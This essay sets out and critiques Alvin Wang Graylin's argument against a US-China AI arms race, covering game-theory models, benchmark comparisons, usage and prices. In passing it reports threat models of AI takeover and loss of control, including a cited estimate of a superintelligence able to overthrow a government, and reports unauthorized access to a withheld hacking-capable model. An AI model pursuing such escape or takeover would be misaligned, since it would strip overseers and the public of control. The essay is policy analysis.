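# Alvin Wang Graylin's argument that a US-China AI arms race is dangerous

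## Who Alvin Wang Graylin is and what he argues

Alvin Wang Graylin is a technology executive turned policy writer who argues that the United States makes itself less safe by treating artificial intelligence (AI) as a race it has to win against China. Many American officials and heads of AI companies believe that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a commanding lead, perhaps permanently. Graylin thinks there is no such lead to win, and that racing for it leaves both countries more exposed to dangers they share. He has made this argument in essays, talks and interviews since January 2025, and has changed parts of it in that time.

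Graylin studied electrical engineering at the University of Washington, then took two master's degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one in electrical engineering and computer science and one in business. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's profile, *Alvin W. Graylin*, he has held senior roles at HTC, Intel, IBM and Trend Micro, founded four start-ups and invested in more than a hundred young companies. His career spans more than 35 years, about two decades of them in China. The Cipher Brief, in *Alvin W. Graylin*, lists his current posts as digital fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis, and professor of AI and technology policy at the University of Washington.

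That background could color his view. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes a career spent helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China, work that trade restrictions between the two countries make harder. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) also calls himself "a beneficiary of the AI boom, not a bystander." None of this settles whether his argument is right, and on at least one point he has moved away from what one might expect of someone with a career in cross-border commerce. In Shao and Graylin's *Virtual Fireside*, an August 2026 exchange with Grace Shao, founder of the newsletter AI Proem, he wrote that he had expected trade to stabilize relations but had found its effect much weaker than he assumed. He now puts more weight on agreements about shared risks, which he thinks need no trust, only that each side sees its own interest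 correctly.

### The position he opposes

Graylin attacks a belief made up of a chain of predictions. It starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined in the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* as intelligence on a par with the average person's, enough to replace people in white-collar jobs. Next comes recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI, so progress compounds and no longer depends on human programmers. That soon yields artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Whoever has ASI then has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals, possibly permanently.

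If the chain holds, even a small lead matters a lot, because a country six months ahead when self-improvement begins might effectively be years ahead by the time its rival gets started. Two policies seem to follow. One is to build as fast as possible and keep regulation light. The other is to slow China down through export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and the tools that make them. Chips are the obvious target because training a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) usually takes an enormous amount of computing power.

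The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the plainest statement of the goal in government. Perry World House notes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the plan is subtitled "Winning the Race" and that its drafters promised victory "will usher in a new golden age of human flourishing." In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason for wanting the lead, saying that the United States can have useful talks with China about AI "because we are in the lead." Graylin quotes this remark and thinks it may be overstated.

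Heads of AI laboratories tend to make the case for racing more reluctantly. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Graylin described an interview with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In his paraphrase, both said they would like to slow down, but China would not, so they had to run as fast as possible. Graylin called this reasoning "complete BS." Amodei had already cited the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in a post calling for action by the US government, according to Goldstein and Salib (2025) in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*.

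Not all of these statements amount to the position Graylin describes. Someone can want America to stay ahead for ordinary reasons, such as jobs, exports or a better military, without believing in a permanent victory, and the quoted line of the Action Plan contains no claim about permanence. Arguments against DSA do not refute that milder view. The laboratory heads are also closer to Graylin's view than his language suggests. If his paraphrase is fair, all three think a slower pace would be safer, and the disagreement is over a factual question, how China would behave.

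### Does commercial interest explain the race story?

Graylin argues that the belief is so widespread because of who benefits from it. Its loudest proponents, he writes, are AI laboratories and their investors, who stand to gain from lighter regulation and more government money. In the exchange with Shao, he compared the industry to Cold War defense contractors, who profited from alarm over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that turned out to be exaggerated. He said the benefits go to a few firms that lobby hard, while the burden is spread thinly across everyone else, so nobody organizes against the belief.

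There is decent evidence for part of this. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, looks back at the National Security Commission on AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from industry. Their 2021 report warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer found that the report shaped later policy and the choice of people who carried it out. So people with a stake in the industry helped write the case for racing, and some of what they recommended would pay companies like theirs.

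Export controls fit the theory less well. They cost chip companies sales, as Graylin himself points out, and the Biden administration imposed the sweeping ones in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release set off the commercial boom. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who has written with Graylin, traces the controls largely to two lines of thought. The first is "compute governance," the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the computing power it needs.

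It is also quite possible that the people promoting the race mean what they say. Goldstein and Salib (2025), who also oppose the race, write that its participants believe the stakes are existential and that the winner will "rule the world." Graylin sometimes agrees that the promoters are sincere. According to the abstract for a 2026 SuperAI talk, *Seeing past the illusion of an AGI windfall mirage*, a few laboratory heads and their investors "have fallen for the fiction" of a giant payout, which implies that they are not lying.

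Graylin does offer one piece of evidence the other way, a survey in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several groups, including staff at frontier laboratories, to forecast American economic growth. The median answer in every group was around 2.5% a year through 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the transformation that executives advertise. Graylin concludes that either the staff are wrong or the executives are pitching to investors. This is a weak test of sincerity, though, because he argues in the same essay that gross domestic product misses much of the benefit of AI, and because a person could expect modest growth until 2030 and still fear a rival's superintelligence after that.

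Financial interest and belief probably reinforce each other. Money helps explain why the race story is so prominent in Washington, but it has no bearing on whether the story is true. Graylin needs his other arguments to show that the story is false.

### How the case developed

He made an early version of those arguments in January 2025, the month DeepSeek startled Washington with a cheap model that could match recent American ones. In *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, Graylin and Triolo (2025) argued that the gap between the two countries' best models had "essentially disappeared" and that American restrictions were backfiring by pushing China toward self-sufficiency. The essay also argued, in Longterm Wiki's summary, that the threat of retaliation can restrain governments but may not restrain extremists and other non-state actors who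 get hold of powerful AI, a claim Graylin has maintained ever since.

For the rest of 2025, Graylin mostly worked on reaching a wider audience and then on developing proposals. In April he gave a seminar at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab called "The Realities of the U.S.-China AI Arms Race," and later in the year a TED talk, "3 possible futures for AI — which will we choose?" In a December public radio interview, NPR's *A tech strategist's take on why the U.S. and China should work* (2025), he argued that the outcome will be either humanity's demise or an era of abundance, and that avoiding the first requires the two countries to stop the arms race and start collaborating. That month he also published "Beyond Rivalry" in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), which proposes several joint institutions, including a shared research center modeled on CERN,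 the European physics laboratory.

*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published in May 2026, contains the core of his theory. It disputes the assumptions behind DSA and argues that Washington has misread the kind of game it is playing. In an article that month for The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, he addressed the same assumption of a decisive race and defined AGI as the ability to replace human cognitive labor. This economic definition matters for what follows because machines can replace office workers gradually, with no single day on which anyone reaches AGI.

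*The AGI Windfall Mirage*, in June, was about the commercial gains from reaching AGI first rather than the national ones. Graylin writes that many laboratory heads and investors assume the first company to get there will capture nearly all of what is paid in white-collar wages, which total about $9 trillion a year in the United States alone. He expects competition to pass most of that value on to the businesses that use AI and eventually to consumers. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that summer, he mainly added a point about regulation, telling the host, James Lindsay, that China regulates its AI industry more heavily than either the United States or Europe.

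In August, Shao and Graylin (2026) described the true race as one between open and closed models in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, a commentary for Fortune. An open-weight model (Graylin usually says "open-source") is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and sells access. Most leading Chinese laboratories release open models, and most leading American ones do not. Shao and Graylin want both governments to treat civilian AI as a global public good and to keep separate programs for national security. In the longer exchange for AI Proem that month, Graylin also predicted that AI will largely align itself with human interests as it grows more capable, and that the risk peaks at about the present stage, which many other critics of the race dispute.

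### The argument in outline

Across these works the reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. There is no lasting prize. AI development has no finish line, and competitors match each advance within months.
2. China is close behind and is mostly pursuing something else, namely diffusion, the spread of "good enough" AI into everyday use across its economy.
3. Racing weakens safety and blocks cooperation. It gives companies a reason to resist rules, and it discourages the two governments from working together against criminals, hackers and terrorists.
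4. Racing therefore adds danger without a matching gain.

The argument depends most on the first premise. If that premise is false and a decisive advantage is available, China being only months behind becomes a reason to race faster, and a government might accept the drawbacks described in the third premise to avoid losing.

The second premise combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that China has kept close, which is supposed to show that denying it chips does not work. The second is that China has other aims, which is supposed to show that America is racing alone. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that perhaps one or two Chinese laboratories share the American fixation on AGI. His own collaborator, Shao, challenged this in Shao and Graylin, replying that it was truer two years earlier and that the founders of Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are all now "very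 serious about AGI."

The third premise also has a complication. Graylin holds that China regulates AI heavily and that this has barely slowed it down. If so, America could adopt similar rules and still compete at full speed, and the race itself is less of an obstacle to safety than the belief that a country can't regulate AI while racing. Graylin would probably accept that, since much of what he wants is for Washington to drop this belief.

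Graylin calls the competition real and the risks genuine, and he does not ask the United States to stop competing. He accepts that the Chinese state can direct private companies when it sees critical national interests at stake. In the exchange with Shao, he granted that the military contest is zero-sum. He supports strict controls around biological, chemical and autonomous weapons.

Graylin concedes several points in favor of export controls in general. He says that they serve legitimate security purposes, that officials may have intelligence the public has not seen, and that the limits on chipmaking equipment have held back Chinese manufacturers in the near term, though they have also sped up the search for domestic substitutes. In a direct conflict, which he considers unlikely, some controls could provide time to strengthen defenses and coordinate with allies. So even a temporary lead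 can have value in his view, and his conclusion depends on that value being smaller than the danger racing adds.

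## The theoretical argument: is there a prize, and what game is being played?

Graylin gives three reasons for doubting that any country can win a decisive strategic advantage. First, AI progress is continuous, with no finish line, and rivals can copy it. He notes that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. Second, the United States cannot preserve a lead by denying China chips, since by his figures the gap has narrowed as the controls tightened. Third, the market is not winner-take-all. In 2025 the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool that works with many models, changed nearly every month. Small models from Alibaba's Qwen family now run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier.

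Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher whose argument appears in Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 73* (2026), shares his view on the first point. Webster thinks that some versions of AGI have already arrived and that others are too remote for anyone to see a path to them. This is a good objection to talk of "reaching AGI first," but a weaker one to the idea of a decisive advantage. Such an advantage requires only a period, perhaps a short one, in which one side can do something the other can't stop, whether or not anyone agrees on what counts as AGI.

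The atomic bomb shows that a country can be the only owner of a terrible weapon and still not gain lasting dominance. Unlike the bomb, though, AI might help its owner design the next version. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who describes another difference. A state can hold nuclear weapons without firing them, which makes deterrence possible, but if the people who fear superintelligence are right, building it is the same act as "firing" it.

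### Could anyone use a lead?

Graylin also argues that a better model does not necessarily give a country an advantage it can use. The Pentagon can take more than 12 months to accredit a model for classified military work. He relays reports that American planners prepared the recent Iran operations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was 20 months old by then. If so, the newest model in a laboratory is a poor guide to what the armed forces can do.

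This is a fair point about the present, but it is only slightly reassuring, because a government that believed it had a decisive weapon could waive its own accreditation rules. Graylin adds that Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays, so his argument explains why America might waste a lead but not why China would. Accreditation also doesn't affect the most important use of AI here, a laboratory using its own unreleased models to build better ones.

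Graylin thinks the country leading in AI could lose its edge within weeks or months unless it is willing to launch an untested, all-out first strike, which would bring a devastating response. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he asked whether a country with a "God model" would switch off its rival's power grid the next day, and answered "probably not," because both sides know how escalation ends. His argument assumes the victim could still retaliate, which people who believe in a decisive advantage deny.

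Governments can guard fissile material, but Graylin thinks securing software and know-how is almost impossible. He cites reports that unauthorized people gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had held back because of its hacking abilities, and the accidental leak of the source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, shares this worry but is more pessimistic about the consequences. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that China could steal a superintelligence while it is still improving itself, and that American laboratories would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going badly wrong. Leakage therefore makes a permanent monopoly less likely, as Graylin says, but it could also make the race more frantic.

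Graylin's last supporting argument is that intelligence does not make a system omnipotent. He argues that a mind with an IQ of a million, shut in a room with nothing but game shows to watch, would have a very limited view of the world, and that real breakthroughs take time because they need data, tools and experiments. That seems right for medicine or weapons engineering. The argument is weaker for AI research, where most experiments run on computers the laboratory already owns. Christiano also thinks that a system trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that humans would have very little chance of competing with.

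### The windfall is a separate question

Graylin makes a parallel argument about money in his essay on the "windfall mirage." The price of a given quality of AI output has been falling more than tenfold a year, so he expects users, not laboratories, to get most of the gains. His example is Cisco, which sold the equipment behind the early internet. It became the world's most valuable company in March 2000, then lost about 86% of its market value in the crash, even though the internet grew as the optimists expected. Its shares did not regain their peak until December 2025. Graylin acknowledges that Anthropic's revenue, which had reached an annual rate of $44 billion by May 2026, looks like a counterexample, but he attributes much of it to a rush of experimentation by customers with no loyalty. Even if he is right about profits, it doesn't follow that the military advantage is also a mirage.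 Nuclear weapons changed what states could do to each other without making any company a fortune on the scale of the AI boom.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

Recursive self-improvement is a reply to all of these arguments. Suppose one country automates AI research three months before its rival, and that automation makes progress, say, ten times as fast. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made thirty months of progress at the old pace. The rival may well still match each model three months after it appears, as Graylin predicts, but at any given moment the two countries' systems are two and a half years of ordinary progress apart. Whether that gap is decisive depends on what the leader can do in three months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind."

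Graylin relies heavily on evidence that competitors catch up within months, but this evidence can't settle the matter because it comes from a period when humans still set the pace of research.

He told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast in mid-2026 that policymakers give too much weight to a fast takeoff. Since then, some well-informed people have come to think one is more likely. Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* on November 13 that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Part of his evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research.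 Christiano gives a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

Others expect much less. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, agrees that models will be superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years, but in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) he doubts that this will make them dramatically different in nature. Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated the question on November 27 in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

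Erdil is the more skeptical of the two, but even his one in five chance within about two years is far too high to treat as a myth. A decisive advantage is less likely, because it would also require the rival to be shut out and the leader to be able and willing to act. Someone can expect fast progress without supporting a race. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty.

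In the chain Graylin attacks, AGI comes before self-improvement. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because current models still lack basic abilities to learn. Yet Patel thinks automated AI research may be close. If so, self-improvement could begin while most office jobs are still safe from automation, and watching for AGI under Graylin's economic definition would give no warning of it.

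### Four kinds of competition

Graylin thinks Washington has also mistaken the kind of contest it is in. He distinguishes four:

- In a simple race, the first to reach a benchmark wins.
- In an arms race, each side relies on secrecy and tries to deny the other what it needs.
- An innovation race runs over many rounds and has many winners. His examples are robotics, AI agents and clean energy.
- A platform race has no end, and a competitor does well when other people build on its products.

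He thinks America is investing in the simple race and the arms race, while China increasingly competes in the other two, where he thinks most of the long-term value lies.

Analysts at RAND, the policy research organization, also distinguish between several kinds of AI race. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five with China, including one to bring AI into national security organizations and one to shape the global technology ecosystem. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) recommends preparing for a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint. But Kahl and Mitre still include innovation among their races, and they claim that reaching the frontier first is not enough for victory, whereas Graylin comes closer to saying that it hardly matters.

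The four categories describe countries' strategies better than they describe the actual competition. One model can top a benchmark, win over developers and help plan an air strike, so a country may be in all four contests without choosing to be. Graylin's own use of history shows that the labels are hard to apply consistently. He recommends the Space Race as a healthier model because it produced spin-offs such as GPS, but in The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, he faults American strategy for echoing the Cold War race to dominate space. These positions can be consistent if he admires the by-products and not the rivalry, but the rivalry motivated the spending that produced them.

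### The Stag Hunt

Graylin's main theoretical argument is that Washington implicitly treats AI as a Prisoner's Dilemma, when the Stag Hunt is a better model. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, which feeds each of them for four weeks, or either can catch a hare alone, which feeds him for one week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

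| Weeks of food for you | The other hunts the stag | The other hunts a hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt the stag | 4 | 0 |
| You hunt a hare | 1 | 1 |

Your best choice depends on the probability *p* that the other hunter will join you. The stag is worth 4*p* weeks on average and the hare is worth 1, so the stag is the better choice only if *p* is above 1/4. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone. The obstacle to hunting the stag together, which is better for both, is doubt about the other player rather than temptation to betray them, so talking can help.

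Graylin compares superintelligence to the stag and everyday uses of AI to the hares. He says America is chasing the stag alone while China collects hares, which leaves America in the worst position in the game. He wants both countries to hunt hares for now and go after the stag together once they know better how to manage the risks.

People who want to race would reject the table's payoff of zero for hunting the stag alone. If a lone hunter catches the stag with probability *q* and keeps a prize worth *W* weeks of food, hunting alone is worth *qW* weeks, which beats a hare, worth one week, whenever *qW* is above 1. If the prize is the whole stag, or eight weeks of food, a chance better than one in eight is enough. Someone who believes in a decisive advantage thinks *W* is enormous, so even a tiny *q* would justify hunting alone. By setting the payoff at zero, Graylin assumes there is no prize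 for going alone, which is the point in dispute, so the Stag Hunt illustrates his view but can't be evidence for it.

The Stag Hunt also leaves out the danger of a race. In the table, a hunter who settles for a hare eats for a week no matter what the other does, but Graylin's larger argument is that an American race puts China at risk too. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, who also liken global AI competition to a Stag Hunt in Fortune (2026), avoid this problem by defining the reward for cooperation differently. Their reward is partly the joint prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the other, and nobody can achieve that alone.

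Graylin qualifies the model by writing that the commercial contest is probably a repeated Stag Hunt and the national security contest a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This is more plausible, but it concedes a lot, because the claim about decisive advantage concerns national security. He must therefore show that cooperation can survive in a Prisoner's Dilemma for the part of the contest that worries Washington most.

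### Does repetition rescue cooperation?

Graylin says the US and China can cooperate because they deal with each other repeatedly, watch each other and can talk. In those conditions, he writes, "the mathematically optimal strategy is tit-for-tat," in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

That claim is too strong, because no strategy is best against every opponent. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Against an opponent who always cooperates, constant defection therefore gets 5 a round and tit-for-tat only 3. Against one who always defects, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and gets 0 instead of 1. Talking doesn't remove the incentive to defect either, since a player who has promised to cooperate still gains by breaking the promise.

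Repeating the game can deter betrayal. Suppose each side threatens to defect forever after a single betrayal, and each values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Betraying now brings 5, followed by 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good as betraying if *d* is at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat is a milder punishment, so it deters betrayal only if the players are more patient. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against it collects 5 and 0 in turn, which beats steady cooperation unless *d* is at least 2/3.

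Two governments that expect to be around for decades could easily meet these conditions. But *d* also has to cover the chance that there is a next round, since a decisive victory would end the game. Suppose a country values next year at 90% of this year, but sees a 50% chance that someone will win for good in the meantime. Its *d* falls to 0.45, and even the harsher threat no longer works. The case for tit-for-tat, like the case for the Stag Hunt, therefore depends on no one being able to win decisively.

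### RAND's model of the same race

Graylin's "Beyond Rivalry" appeared in the same Stanford volume as an essay that uses game theory to model the US-China race. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner, Alvin Moon and Jason Matheny, all of RAND, wrote that essay (Project Liberty Institute, *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*, 2025). Abraham, Kavner and Moon also set out a full model in a 2025 RAND report, which includes elements missing from Graylin's version of the argument.

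In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, its gains from using the technology later. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents catastrophes such as losing control of the system. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and a loss of *c*. If the gain is larger, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and both countries race. If the loss is larger, it is a coordination game much like the Stag Hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

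For example, suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and *x* is one quarter. Accelerating alone is then worth a quarter of the 8-point difference, or 2. If the shared risk reduces each country's result by less than 2, they race. If the reduction is 3, each gets 6 when both hold back and would get only 5 by accelerating alone. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race, because it faces the danger either way and would get 3 by racing but only 1 by holding back.

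Graylin's three objections fit this model. If others can copy each advance and most of the value comes from using AI, *B* is close to *A*. There is then little to gain by rushing, and even a modest risk makes restraint stable. He only has to show that the prize is small compared with the danger. The RAND researchers, however, assume that AGI is a discontinuous event and that exactly one country gets there first.

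In Abraham and colleagues' repeated version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round and end play. When arrival is unlikely, the ordinary returns from each round matter most, and cooperation can last if both countries gain more from developing steadily than from both rushing. As arrival becomes likely, later rounds matter less, and the countries' incentives become closer to those of a one-shot game. Cooperation is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI still looks distant, which is a problem for Graylin's plan to leave the joint hunt for the stag until later. Abraham and colleagues also stress that a country can punish cheating only if it can detect it, so agreements need verification.

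Small changes in such models produce very different results. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between the same two countries. It finds that they end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most growth.

### Cooperation even if the prize is real

Graylin argues mainly that the race has no prize, but his conclusion can also follow if it has one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage. They argue that this advantage makes a race dangerous because it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. They call the result a "trust dilemma" rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) adds that the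 closer the race is, the more sense a truce makes.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quantifies this idea. In its model, winning is worth *W*, losing is worth −*W*, and losing control of the AI is worth −*D* to both sides. If neither side builds, both get zero. Building alone then beats mutual restraint only if the chance of losing control is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If *D* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 10%, and at any higher risk the game is a Stag Hunt. Fear of losing doesn't change the threshold, because it matters only when the other side is building, and in that case building is already the best reply.

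This is a stronger argument than Graylin's own because it holds even if Patel is right about self-improvement. But it depends on a judgment about how the harm of disaster compares with the benefit of victory. One reader of the essay objected that the benefit could be as large as the harm, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Even above the threshold, restraint is worthwhile only for a country that expects its rival to hold back too.

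## The measured evidence: how close is China, and what is it aiming at?

In May 2026, Graylin wrote that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. His essay doesn't name the studies behind either figure. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, also puts the gap at two to three months in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. But Zhang thinks that before DeepSeek's rise the gap was two to three years, so he and Graylin disagree about how much it has shrunk.

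Most independent measurements show a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind.

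The same evaluation suggests that a figure like two months could come from the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, on which V4 Pro roughly matched American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of them never published, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. For these reasons its estimate deserves more weight than the developer's, even though an American agency might be expected to find America ahead.

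### What a gap of 2.7% means

Graylin also cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The number comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating.

That percentage means very little, because ratings of this kind have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing which model people prefer. The difference in points is meaningful, because under the standard formula a model that leads by *D* points wins a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of its contests. A lead of 39 points therefore means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

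The 39-point gap that Graylin treats as near parity is compatible with a lag of several months. The top American rating rose by only 98 points between February 2025 and March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, 39 points is roughly five months of progress. Stanford HAI also warns that a high place on Arena may partly reflect tuning to the platform.

A test can also hide a gap by being too easy. These are some of the scores from CAISI's evaluation:

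| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Both models score near the maximum on the first two tests, which leaves little room for a visible difference between them. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it more than nine times in ten.

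### The newest models

China got closer to the US over the summer. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that it placed higher in Arena's text ranking than Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship until June. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

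The British and American government institutes then tested K3 on hacking, and it did much worse. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, but the best American models did so 20 times on average. The institutes had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare raw ability, not what an ordinary customer could do.

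Hacking is only one skill, and even there China is catching up. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK institute found the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Such percentages are hard to convert into months. In late November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

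China seems to have been four to eight months behind the US in the middle of 2026, which is closer than a year earlier but not as close as Graylin says.

Even a correct count of months can understate the gap in ability when progress speeds up. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which are not all Chinese, have lagged closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. But the average gap on its index was 8 points, which would take about seven months at the frontier's longer-run trend of 14 points a year. The frontier seems to have been moving faster than that trend, so the same gap in ability equals fewer months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses that K3 is six months behind and makes the same point: "This is less months than before, but the months are denser now."

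### Usage, prices and spending

Graylin's evidence on the popularity of Chinese models comes mostly from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account. By his count, Chinese models held four of the top six places in April 2026, six of the top ten at the end of May, and seven of the top ten in July, including the top six.

That is a big change, but OpenRouter covers only part of the market. It misses customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, people who use chatbot apps and, as Graylin points out, companies that run Chinese open models on their own machines, so it undercounts both sides. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the most-used model on the platform, handled about 85 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in the 30 days to early October. By Graylin's figure, people in China were using 140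 trillion tokens a day in March, a rate at which 85 trillion would take about 15 hours.

Token counts also favor cheap models because people use them more freely. Graylin agrees, and in his exchange with Shao he called the July ranking "a price story, not a capability story."

He also notes that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026, a figure from the state news agency Xinhua. The number is hard to interpret because one user or automated system can download several of the nearly 400 Qwen models repeatedly. The 180,000 modified versions of Qwen are better evidence of influence, because modifying a model takes some work.

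Graylin says Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones. In June he listed DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens and GPT-5.5 at $30, which is 34 times as much. A month earlier, CAISI had listed V4 Pro at $3.48, exactly four times Graylin's figure, so he may have used a discount or a later price cut. At CAISI's price, GPT-5.5 costs about nine times as much as V4 Pro, which is close to Graylin's usual estimate.

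But this compares a weaker model with a stronger one. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and measured the cost of finishing the same tasks. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. Kimi K3, which is nearer the frontier, cost only 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8 when it came out. So some of the discount Graylin describes is the usual discount for a model behind the frontier.

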